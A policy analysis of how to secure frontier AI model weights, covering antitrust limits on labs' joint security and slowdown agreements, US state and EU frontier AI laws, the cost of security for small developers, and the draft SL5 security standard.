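Europe also has a close precedent on agreements not to exceed a minimum standard. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. Each company was free to do only what the law required, but agreeing with the others to do no more was an offence.

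Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021) uses mainly EU law to examine proposals for cooperation between AI developers. They find tensions with competition law but think careful design can reduce many of them, which is consistent with the differences between the three agreements.

### The 2026 request for a waiver

The issue became urgent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Limits on progress carry a greater antitrust risk than safety standards because they restrict output much more directly.

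Within a week, on 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports the claim that the alleged agreement could harm paying subscribers.

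The complaint contains no leaked documents and, as Stan recounts, relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not intend to wait for one. Its policy chief then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies understood the legal risk, and their decision to proceed without one as proof of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, which *Professional Engineers* does not require them to do.

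Filing a complaint shows how quickly private plaintiffs can act, and that a company asking for permission in public may be supplying evidence against itself, though it does not prove that the companies agreed on anything.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. The government was unsympathetic to the request. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion, and he worried that the regulations would shield established companies from new rivals. Two commentators, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How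 to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the request as "a ruse".

Narrower proposals have had a better reception. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 that would give an antitrust exemption to AI labs that share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in that year's defence legislation. Felstead describes an earlier draft from the Law Reform Institute that would protect companies that exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or mitigate a "frontier model risk".

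All of these resemble the 2015 Act, and as described they would mainly help developers exchange threat data, which is different from promising to meet a standard and even more different from promising to delay a model. To protect the delay agreement, Congress would have to pass something much closer to the broad exemption that officials have criticised.

### Agency guidance

Agencies can also reassure companies without a new law. The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations that were very unlikely to do harm, such as those whose members together held no more than 20% of a market. Felstead concedes that such a limit would not help the leading AI labs, and he proposes new guidelines with an explicit safe harbour for safety research. Anthropic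 asked regulators for guidance on safety coordination as early as 2024.

A group of companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. The department explains how it would probably respond in a business review letter. This process would suit a common security standard well, because officials could examine the standard's text and procedures.

In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most of them opposed an antitrust exemption, and many wanted guidance or review letters. A security standard is an easier case, and one expert suggested that a standards organisation might handle safety concerns under existing law. Another warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI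 Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Guidance does not bind private plaintiffs. A letter from the Justice Department would not have stopped the four consumers from suing, although a court might have found it persuasive. A later administration can also reverse the guidance.

### Obeying a law and lobbying for one

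If Congress required every frontier developer to reach SL3 before releasing a model, A, B and C could all delay their models without violating the Sherman Act. The effect on customers might be the same as under the private agreement, but legislators, whom voters can hold responsible, would decide how much competition to give up, rather than companies that may profit from reducing it.

Informal encouragement from officials does not exempt an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known of their price-support scheme and tacitly approved it. The Supreme Court held that neither would have given them immunity. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, announced in September 2026, encouraged developers to admit independent evaluators.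 Such encouragement makes prosecution less likely, but it does not turn a private agreement into a legal duty.

State laws need more care because a state can replace competition with regulation only if it supervises what it leaves to private companies. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a California scheme that required wine producers to set resale prices and enforced those prices without reviewing them. If a state told developers to follow whatever security standard a consortium chose, without reviewing it, the consortium might face the same objection. The federal arrangement for the electricity grid avoids this problem because a regulator must approve the industry's standards before they become binding.

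Companies may also campaign together for a law, even one they hope will burden their rivals. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act regulates business, not attempts to influence the government. Labs A, B and C could therefore jointly ask Congress for a security mandate without violating the Act, though Ferguson's suspicion is a reason for Congress to examine such a request closely.

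This protection does not cover sham petitions, where companies use the process itself to harass a rival and do not care about the result, or agreements that companies carry out while they wait for the law. Under Allied Tube, lobbying a private standards body is not the same as lobbying a legislature, even if legislatures usually adopt the body's code. Developers who help write a standard that Congress later makes binding would still have to follow fair procedures while writing it.

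By November 2026, Amodei had moved towards legislation. In his second essay, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of development. Developers would not need an antitrust waiver to comply with it.

### Whether legal risk favours a mandate

The payoffs used earlier for two labs show how legal risk could undermine a voluntary agreement. When both labs secure their weights, each gets 8, and a lab should join if it is at least two-thirds confident that its rival will too. Suppose that a successful agreement also exposes each lab to lawsuits with an expected cost of L. The lab should then join only if

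(8 − L)p + 4(1 − p) > 7p + 6(1 − p)

where p is the chance that the rival joins. This simplifies to p > 2/(3 − L). If L is 0.5, the lab needs to be more than 80% confident in its rival. If L is 1, no amount of confidence is enough. A modest legal risk can therefore prevent an agreement that was only slightly worthwhile to begin with.

Antitrust risk arises from agreements between labs, not from security itself. Any lab can move to SL3 alone, hire an outside auditor and publish the result. If several labs did so independently, each could see what the others were doing without promising anything. Even for agreements, the risk is close to zero when labs share threat data, and probably small when they adopt an open standard that leaves members free to go further. A company that blames antitrust law for its weak security is therefore not very convincing.

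Competitors can usually write a security standard together without breaking antitrust law, but the penalties strong enough to make a reluctant lab comply, such as delaying its model or cutting off its computing power, are the most likely to violate it. A private consortium is left with milder penalties, while a regulator like the one in RAND's SAFE-AI proposal could order a halt. This limit on private enforcement supports a mandate more strongly than the general claim that antitrust law prevents cooperation.

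Congress could legalise stronger private penalties, as supporters of an exemption might propose, but this would only permit companies to cooperate. Lab C could still refuse to join, and A and B would still have no reason to take into account the harm that a theft does to outsiders. It would also let the leading labs decide when a competitor may sell its product, which is the power that antitrust law is chiefly meant to deny them.

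The required level of security affects both arguments. If SL3 delays the leading labs only slightly, a standard at that level restricts output very little, and a review letter from the Justice Department would probably give them enough confidence to adopt it. If SL4 slowed everyone's research substantially, plaintiffs could argue that a promise to reach it was an agreement to develop models more slowly. Companies would then face the greatest legal risk at the security levels they are least willing to pay for on their own.

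## Which developers current and proposed laws cover, and the burden on small ones

A legal mandate would spare developers the antitrust risk of agreeing on penalties among themselves, but it would protect the public only if it required a specific level of security from every developer whose model a thief might want. By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed frontier AI laws that cover weight security. The American laws require large developers to describe their security but set no minimum, and most of their duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. This threshold saves small firms the cost of complying, but a small firm can also hold a dangerous model.

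### Thresholds and dates

The table shows which developers owe the full set of duties under each law. "Operations" are the calculations a computer performs to train a model.

| Law | Developers with full duties | Weight security | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | "Adequate" protection | Rules apply from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
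| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow own practices | Signed 29 September 2025, in force 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Signed 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026, in force 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same, with a yearly outside audit | Signed 6 July 2026, in force 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

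The California Legislature acted first, with the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025). In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected it to become the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that legislators would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The original bill also covered developers based on their spending on computing, but the amendments replaced that test with the $500 million revenue threshold, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act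 for Frontier AI Models* dates the final signature to March 2026.

Illinois followed in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three states use the same core template, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that together they have essentially created a national framework. The framework's weight security provisions are disclosure requirements.

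### What the three states require

California, New York and Illinois each require a large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* says the framework must cover, among other topics, how the developer protects unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same clause.

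None of these laws specifies an attacker that the developer must be able to stop. Suppose lab A promises in its framework to protect against amateurs, and lab B promises to protect against crime syndicates. Both have described their practices, so both comply. But a developer must also follow its own framework, so B would break the law if it let its defences slip to A's level, while A could stay at that level indefinitely. A law that enforces promises without setting a minimum therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less.

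A developer can also weaken its security commitments. The New York and Illinois laws require it to publish a materially changed framework and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need officials' approval. Anthropic's 2026 decision to turn SL4 from a commitment into a recommendation would therefore have been lawful under these rules, provided the company published its justification.

The New York and Illinois laws define catastrophic risk in a way that covers some thefts of model weights but not others. The definition includes the risk that a developer's "storage" of a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That would cover a thief who used stolen weights to get expert help with a biological weapon. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight,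 so the definition might not cover a criminal who closely supervised a stolen model. It also would not cover a foreign developer that used the weights to catch up with the frontier. A company that prepared only for the catastrophes defined in these laws could fail to guard against some of the thieves a security standard is meant to stop.

New York and Illinois have also copied California's narrow reporting rule, under which a theft of weights automatically counts as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. Developers in both states have 72 hours to report an incident.

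### Enforcement and audits

Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires independent third-party safety audits of frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state to do so. From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an auditor once a year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

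The auditor can read the unredacted framework and other materials reasonably necessary for the audit, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. An auditor could therefore see exceptions like those Anthropic redacted from its August 2026 report.

The auditor's main task is to decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. On weight security, that means checking the developer's practices against its own framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, but the Act does not require a simulated theft. A developer with a modest framework could pass every year without anyone finding out whether a crime syndicate could steal its weights.

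The penalties are small for the largest companies. In New York and Illinois, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and private citizens cannot sue. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of $500 million in revenue and about 0.004% of $68 billion. If breaking its own framework saved a company $50 million a year, a single penalty would hardly deter it, though penalties for several violations or bad publicity might. Under RAND's SAFE-AI proposal, a regulator could halt a developer's work.

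A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services has some room to strengthen the Act, because it can adopt rules to implement it and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could probably ask developers to state which class of attacker their defences should stop. It is less clear whether the office could require them to stop that attacker, because its express power to add requirements concerns reporting and publication.

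All three states also require large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. If a standards body published a scale of weight security levels, developers would have to address it without any new state law, but they could still choose a low level and explain why.

### Developers below the revenue threshold

A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" in these laws even if it has no revenue. In New York and Illinois, it must publish a basic report about each model it releases, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers do not have to publish a framework, so they do not have to explain how they protect their weights. The main penalty clauses of both laws also apply only to large developers, which weakens the duties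 that smaller ones do have.

The revenue test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. Suppose a start-up earns $100 million in 2027, finishes a frontier model in January 2028 and earns $3 billion that year. It would not count as a large developer until January 2029, a year after its weights became worth stealing. A company can also train models with investors' money long before it earns much from customers, so its revenue may be lowest when it first reaches the frontier. New York's original test, which was based on computing spending, would have been more likely to cover such a firm.

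A fixed computation threshold becomes a weaker test of capability as algorithms improve. RAND reported that better algorithms were halving the computation needed about every eight months. At that pace, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model two years later with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth as many. It would fall outside all three state laws, whatever its revenue.

New York's law has two other gaps. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it may not cover an unreleased model that a company keeps elsewhere. It also exempts accredited New York colleges and universities engaged in academic research on AI models. This exemption matters little for now because few universities can afford a frontier training run, but a dangerous model stolen from a university could do as much harm as one stolen from a company.

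### The European Union's duty to provide adequate security

The EU AI Act requires developers to protect their most capable models, whereas the American laws only require them to describe how they do so. The Act also reaches further abroad. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that it covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. A Chinese developer that sells a model in Europe can therefore fall within the Act, though American state regulators may be unable to inspect that developer.

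The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those that pose systemic risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It has no revenue test, so it covers a small company with a powerful model. But the duties apply to models placed on the market, so they may not cover a model that its developer uses only internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2. The state laws are better on this point because they require developers' frameworks to address catastrophic risk from internal use.

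A Code of Practice details the Act's requirements. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can follow the Code or show in another way that they comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, inspect models and order recalls.

Developers that sign the Code promise an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their models and physical infrastructure throughout each model's life, according to the Future of Life Institute's edition of the text. They must keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable. Each signatory must also define which attackers its defences should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Those are roughly the attackers in RAND's SL3. Each signatory still decides how capable an insider or criminal to plan for, so two signatories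 could reach quite different levels of security.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code's safety and security chapter would set a minimum standard far beyond current industry practice if developers adopt it widely. Most of the public dispute has been about who would sign. According to GPAI Safeguards, a website about the rules, Meta refused to sign the Code and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to show in another way that its security is adequate. A regulator will find it harder to compare companies that use different methods.

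The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption follows from the argument about substitutes, and it also helps small developers. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed ones, so a company trailing the leaders by much more than that may need no special protection for its weights.

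As with Google DeepMind's similar exception, an assessor should compare each dangerous ability separately. Otherwise, a closed model that was worse overall but better at hacking would be exempt from the security commitment.

One document can serve several of these laws, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does. This reduces the burden of overlapping rules, but the shared document will probably be no more specific about security than the strictest law requires.

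### Federal proposals

Congress had not enacted a comparable federal law by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes one based on the three state laws. Companies would have to "implement cybersecurity and insider-threat protections to secure unreleased model weights". This is a duty to act rather than to disclose, but it doesn't specify a security level or which attackers companies must defend against. OpenAI would also require companies to report unauthorised access to sensitive weights as a critical incident, without the states' condition that someone must be hurt. However, the reporting proposal refers to incidents involving deployed models, so the theft of an unreleased model might still go unreported.

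OpenAI wants CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models, to evaluate the most capable ones before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Separately, CAISI-certified organisations would regularly assess companies above certain capability thresholds, including their security. These assessments are the part of the proposal closest to a common standard, because they would cover developers based on what their models can do, and a certified assessor could compare them by the same method.

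The proposal would also override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warns that Congress could do this quickly, while the federal test methods, definitions and assessors might take years to put in place. Developers could lose their state duties before the federal ones worked, and the published frameworks for weight security would lose their legal force before a standard replaced them. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping the state laws in effect until the federal requirements took over.

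Anthropic published a different proposal eight days after OpenAI's. As the Institute for Security and Technology describes it, the government would test advanced models much as the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft, and could block or reverse the deployment of those that fail. If the tests covered weight protection, that power would make a security requirement easier to enforce. But a rule that takes effect at deployment would not protect a model between the end of training and its release, when the fewest other models can match it.

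The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, appeared at about the same time. None of these proposals specifies who would set the required security level or how it would change as models improve.

In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* widened the company's earlier proposal, asking governments to require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Including hosts would cover the cloud providers that hold copies of the weights, but the wider proposal would also cover many more small businesses. A company that only uses a chatbot does not hold the weights, so a sensible law would require much less of it than of a company that hosts them.

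The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, relies on voluntary commitments. Its minimum standards for developers' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards specify a level of weight security, Congress or the states could adopt them, as Congress did with the electricity industry's reliability rules. Until one of them does, a developer that did not join the accord would have no obligations under it, and thieves might target that developer.

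### How many developers a standard would bind

The Institute for Security and Technology counts "roughly five frontier labs" at present. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies the Illinois law covers. Some of the dozen or so companies with published safety policies may not have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

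An exact count of frontier developers is difficult because they often keep their training computation private. New York and Illinois should soon provide a partial count. From January 2027, both states require large frontier developers to file disclosure statements, and both will publish a list of those that have filed. The lists will leave out developers with frontier models but less than $500 million in revenue, and these matter most to the argument about small firms. A federal registry based on computation or capability alone could include them.

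Running a regulator costs a modest amount because there are so few large developers. New York and Illinois will both charge large developers pro rata shares of that cost. If a security regulator cost $20 million a year and five companies split it equally, each would pay $4 million, or 0.8% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. If they paid in proportion to revenue, the smallest would pay much less. The security measures are likely to cost developers far more than the regulator does.

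### What a fixed cost does to a small firm

There is little public evidence on what strong security costs, but a hypothetical figure can show how the burden changes with a developer's size. Suppose a required level of security costs every developer $50 million a year, regardless of revenue.

| Yearly revenue | Security cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $500 million | 10% |
| $2.5 billion | 2% |
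| $5 billion | 1% |
| $68 billion | 0.07% |

Complying with the same rule would take about 136 times as large a share of revenue at the smallest firm as at the largest. If it took 10% of a small firm's revenue, it could consume all of the firm's profit or force it to cut research, while the rule would have little effect on the largest company.

The true difference is probably smaller, because some security costs grow with the company. A developer with thousands of employees must vet more people, and one that rents computers from several cloud providers must protect more sites. If these extra costs brought the largest company's bill to $250 million, it would spend about 0.4% of revenue. A firm with 100 employees and one data centre may have fewer points of entry to secure, but it would still have some fixed costs, such as round-the-clock monitoring and specialists to test its defences.

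Comparing the cost with revenue can also exaggerate the burden on a young company. For a start-up that has no sales but spends $1 billion a year of its investors' money, a $50 million cost is 5% of the budget. Investors willing to fund a frontier training run may accept that, particularly if customers ask how well the company protects its model. The burden is hardest to bear for a firm with a strong model, small revenue and investors reluctant to put in more money.

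With a sharp threshold, a small increase in revenue can also bring a large cost. If a standard that cost $50 million applied only above $500 million in revenue, a company that grew from $499 million to $501 million would have to pay the full $50 million. At a 30% profit margin, it would need about $167 million in additional sales to recover that cost. Some firms might avoid growing past the threshold or move part of their business to another company. The state laws make the second tactic harder by counting the revenue of affiliates.

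### Whether large companies gain from costly rules

Critics such as Rand Paul and Andrew Ferguson suspect that costly rules protect large companies from competitors. A rule could do this even if the large company also had to pay to comply. A developer with $68 billion in revenue and a 30% profit margin would recover a $50 million security bill if, because of the rule, it took $167 million in sales from weaker rivals, which is about a quarter of one percent of its revenue.

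Some evidence suggests that leading AI companies favour regulation. Carahsoft, which sells technology to government agencies, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill throughout the legislative process. The bill puts its costliest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, which gives smaller rivals an advantage, so a wish to hinder those rivals doesn't easily explain the two companies' support. A simpler explanation is that both already published safety frameworks and wanted others to do the same. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in replacing several state laws with one federal law, which would make compliance cheaper.

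Suspicion is more justified when companies support a list of required security controls that matches what they have already bought, since they would pay almost nothing extra while their competitors would pay the full cost. OpenAI's June proposal warns against "locking today's industry structure into law". Legislators can check the details of a proposal for this problem by asking which companies would have to spend money and which would only have to fill in a form.

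Supporters of the state laws answer that the duties fall on companies that can bear them. In Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*, Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, argues that requiring the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents does not burden innovation. His argument is convincing for assessments and reports but less so for SL4, which would require new hardware and could slow research.

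### Ways to reduce the burden

Graded duties would help most small developers. If the required protection depended on what a model could do, a firm training a weak model would have to do little, even if it had large revenue. Grading by capability would also avoid the jump in duties at $500 million in revenue, although a firm would face a new jump whenever its model crossed a danger threshold. It could prepare by building the next level of security before starting a training run likely to need it.

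Small developers could spread the fixed cost by sharing facilities. If five of them used one secure data centre that cost $50 million a year, each would pay $10 million, or 2% of revenue for a firm earning $500 million. A thief who broke in could take all five models, but if the models were close substitutes, a thief would need only one. Suppose each firm alone would have a 40% yearly chance of losing its weights. If the thefts were independent, the chance that at least one model was stolen in a given year would be about 92%. A shared facility with a 5% yearly chance of theft would be much safer for the public, even though one failure would hurt all five firms.

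Small developers may not want to use a facility run by a competitor such as Google or Amazon. An independent operator, or strict rules preventing the host from reading tenants' weights, would reduce this concern. The law would have to require inspections of the operator, since a weakness in its security would affect every tenant.

The government could provide the facility or pay part of the cost. California's SB 53 is a partial precedent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers that the law establishes at the University of California. CalCompute is meant to provide computing infrastructure, but a similar cluster built to a high security level could also protect its users' weights.

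A subsidy could instead limit what each firm pays, for example by covering any required security cost above 2% of a developer's revenue. If the required security cost $50 million, a firm with $500 million in revenue would pay $10 million and the public would pay $40 million. A firm with $2.5 billion in revenue would pay the full $50 million. The subsidy would shrink gradually as a firm grew, so its share would never jump suddenly. Taxpayers would need some protection against inflated security costs, such as an inspector's approval of the budget.

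### A small firm with a frontier-level model

Exempting small firms works well only if their models are less dangerous. If a company with $200 million in revenue trains a model as capable as the leaders', a revenue exemption lets it guard the weights less securely, and thieves can target it instead of the larger companies. The larger companies' customers would then pay for security that protected the public much less than it seemed to.

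The earlier example of three labs gives a rough test of whether to bind such a company. Suppose a single thief makes one attempt a year and chooses the easiest lab. That lab is the small firm, which has a 40% chance of theft and could match its rivals' 5% by spending $50 million a year. This would cut the public's risk by 35 percentage points, so the spending would be worthwhile if a theft caused more than about $143 million in expected harm. A theft would meet that threshold if it had a one-in-seven chance of leading to an incident with $1 billion in damage, the amount New York and Illinois treat as catastrophic. If thieves made an attempt only once in ten years, the expected harm from each theft would have to exceed $1.43 billion.

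This calculation does not depend on the firm's revenue. How much protection the public needs depends on the model's abilities, even when the firm earns too little to pay for that protection. A law can therefore use capability, with computation as a first screen, to determine which developers must meet the standard, and use revenue to set how much help they receive.

Some small firms might still be unable to comply, for example because the secure facility had no space. A regulator would then have to either stop them from training or keeping the model until they could protect it, or let them continue with weaker security. Stopping them would reduce competition at the frontier, which could raise prices and leave fewer independent researchers, while letting them continue would give thieves another target. The case for stopping them is strongest when the model has a dangerous ability that no open-weight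 model shares, and weak when a thief could download an equivalent model.

A strict security rule would also give a small developer a reason to publish its weights. The state laws require frameworks to cover only unreleased weights, so a firm that released its model for download would have no weights left to secure. If a mandate used the same wording, a company facing a $50 million security bill could avoid it by publishing the model, which would make the weights available to the people the law was meant to keep from stealing them. A standard that covered small firms would therefore need a separate test of whether a model was safe to publish.

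## Whether a mandate would freeze immature security practice

A premature law could cover every dangerous model and still leave weights less safe than no law would, because it could require the wrong protection. Nobody has yet shown how to keep the strongest state attackers out of a frontier lab without badly slowing its research. If legislators turned today's best guesses into law, companies would have to keep paying for those measures after better ones appeared. Inspectors would check for the listed measures, since that is easier than finding out whether the lab could keep out a spy agency. A company that passed could point to its certificate after a theft, so it would have less reason to do more than the law required.

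Anthropic's experience supports this objection. Its early policies listed the controls required at each safety level. In October 2024 it made the ASL-3 requirements less detailed and more focused on outcomes, and it now calls a specific list of controls for future capability levels "overly rigid". It would rather specify which attackers a developer must address and what kind of argument the developer must make. Flexible rules also suit the company, because a general requirement is harder to break than a specific one. But Anthropic still uses its safety levels to describe its existing safeguards, so its objection is to listing controls for models that do not exist yet.

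Confidential computing shows how hard it is to time a requirement. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that it would greatly improve weight security, yet in mid-2024 it was not ready for production. Two years later, the leaders Gekker and colleagues surveyed still ranked it fourth among the most important tasks in AI security. A tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights ranked eighth.

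### What has changed since 2024

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 unattainable, thinking that no combination of off-the-shelf products and standard practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It has since become more optimistic about one use, running finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that companies can now build SL5 facilities for this purpose with proven technologies. The design splits the system into isolated parts connected by data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the most critical components behave as intended.

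These facilities would not suit most of a frontier lab's work. Their connections are limited, their software is fixed and few people may enter, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trial deployments. They also protect a model only after training, so a thief could still take the weights from wherever the company trained it. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its conclusion rests on engineering analysis rather than on a working facility that has survived an attack.

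SL4 is less remote, but experts disagreed most about the measures at SL4 and SL5 that would greatly reduce productivity and collaboration. Some told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number of people authorised to access them to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. If legislators wrote either view into a list of required controls, they would be making law on a question that specialists still dispute.

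### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) at the SL5 Task Force, is the most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into requirements. The task force is a non-profit project that drew on about 100 specialists, including security engineers from frontier labs. The preliminary draft, version 0.1, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It is meant mainly for a lab close to fully automating AI research.

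The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to, but it does not ask them to adopt it at once. The draft therefore begins with facilities, hardware and workforce, which take years to prepare. A company can change a password policy in a day, but it cannot quickly shield a finished building, redesign a chip or vet hundreds of employees.

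The draft is an "overlay" on SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls published by the US standards agency NIST. Many of the catalogue's entries contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. One requires access control vestibules (small spaces between two interlocking doors) at locations the organisation chooses, and the overlay specifies every entrance to and exit from the areas that hold protected information. The overlay also adds guidance for AI to other entries. Thiergart and colleagues chose this format because high-security organisations already use the catalogue and an overlay makes it easy to see what SL5 adds.

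The SL5 Task Force's online edition, updated in June 2026, contains 43 controls in ten families. These controls are only part of what SL5 would need, and later versions will add most of the controls from existing high-security government baselines.

Under the draft, a lab would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. It would keep the weights there in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and signed code could run. Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks, which Thiergart and colleagues concede might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They list this as an open question and ask for evidence that could change the requirement.

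### Settled and provisional controls

Two-person approval is among the most settled of the 43 controls. Under the draft, two authorised people must approve sensitive operations on protected models, and at least one of them must hold the highest of five internal clearance levels. The method is old, it doesn't depend on how AI models work, and Anthropic already uses a version of it. The vestibules are equally familiar. A law requiring either control would probably still make sense in five years.

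The limit on how fast data can leave an enclave is less settled. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce it, so that it holds even if every other defence fails. They do not specify a number, because the limit depends on the size of the model and how much legitimate output has to leave.

Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, and people and AI agents outside the enclave need a million tokens of output per second. At about four bytes per token, the connection must carry 32 megabits per second, and a thief who used all of that bandwidth could copy the weights in under six days. If the company kept 90% of the output inside the enclave, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning, it could lower the limit to 3.2 megabits per second, and the theft would take about 58 days. The draft leaves this limit blank, so the control it requires could be strong or weak.

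RAND's experts also disagreed about rate limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

A third control requires companies to screen all incoming data for content designed to corrupt or manipulate their AI models, such as poisoned training examples. Thiergart and colleagues describe reliable detection as "an open research problem" and consider the best available methods insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They therefore also require companies to hold outside data in a separate staging area and to invest in better detection. An inspector could confirm that a company had bought a screening tool, but not that the tool would stop an attack by a state. If legislators made this control binding now, they would be rewarding paperwork, as critics fear.

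Even the settled controls need someone to verify them. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and the Task Force lists as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Experience in health care and defence suggests it does not.

### Four designs for a rule that can change

Legislators can keep a binding standard from going out of date in several ways. The table shows how each might deal with confidential computing.

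| Design | What the rule might require |
|---|---|
| Protection target | Stop a specified attacker, with or without confidential computing |
| Floor with later levels phased in | SL3 now, and confidential computing in data centres begun after a set date |
| Scheduled revision | Whatever a standards body decides at each two-yearly review |
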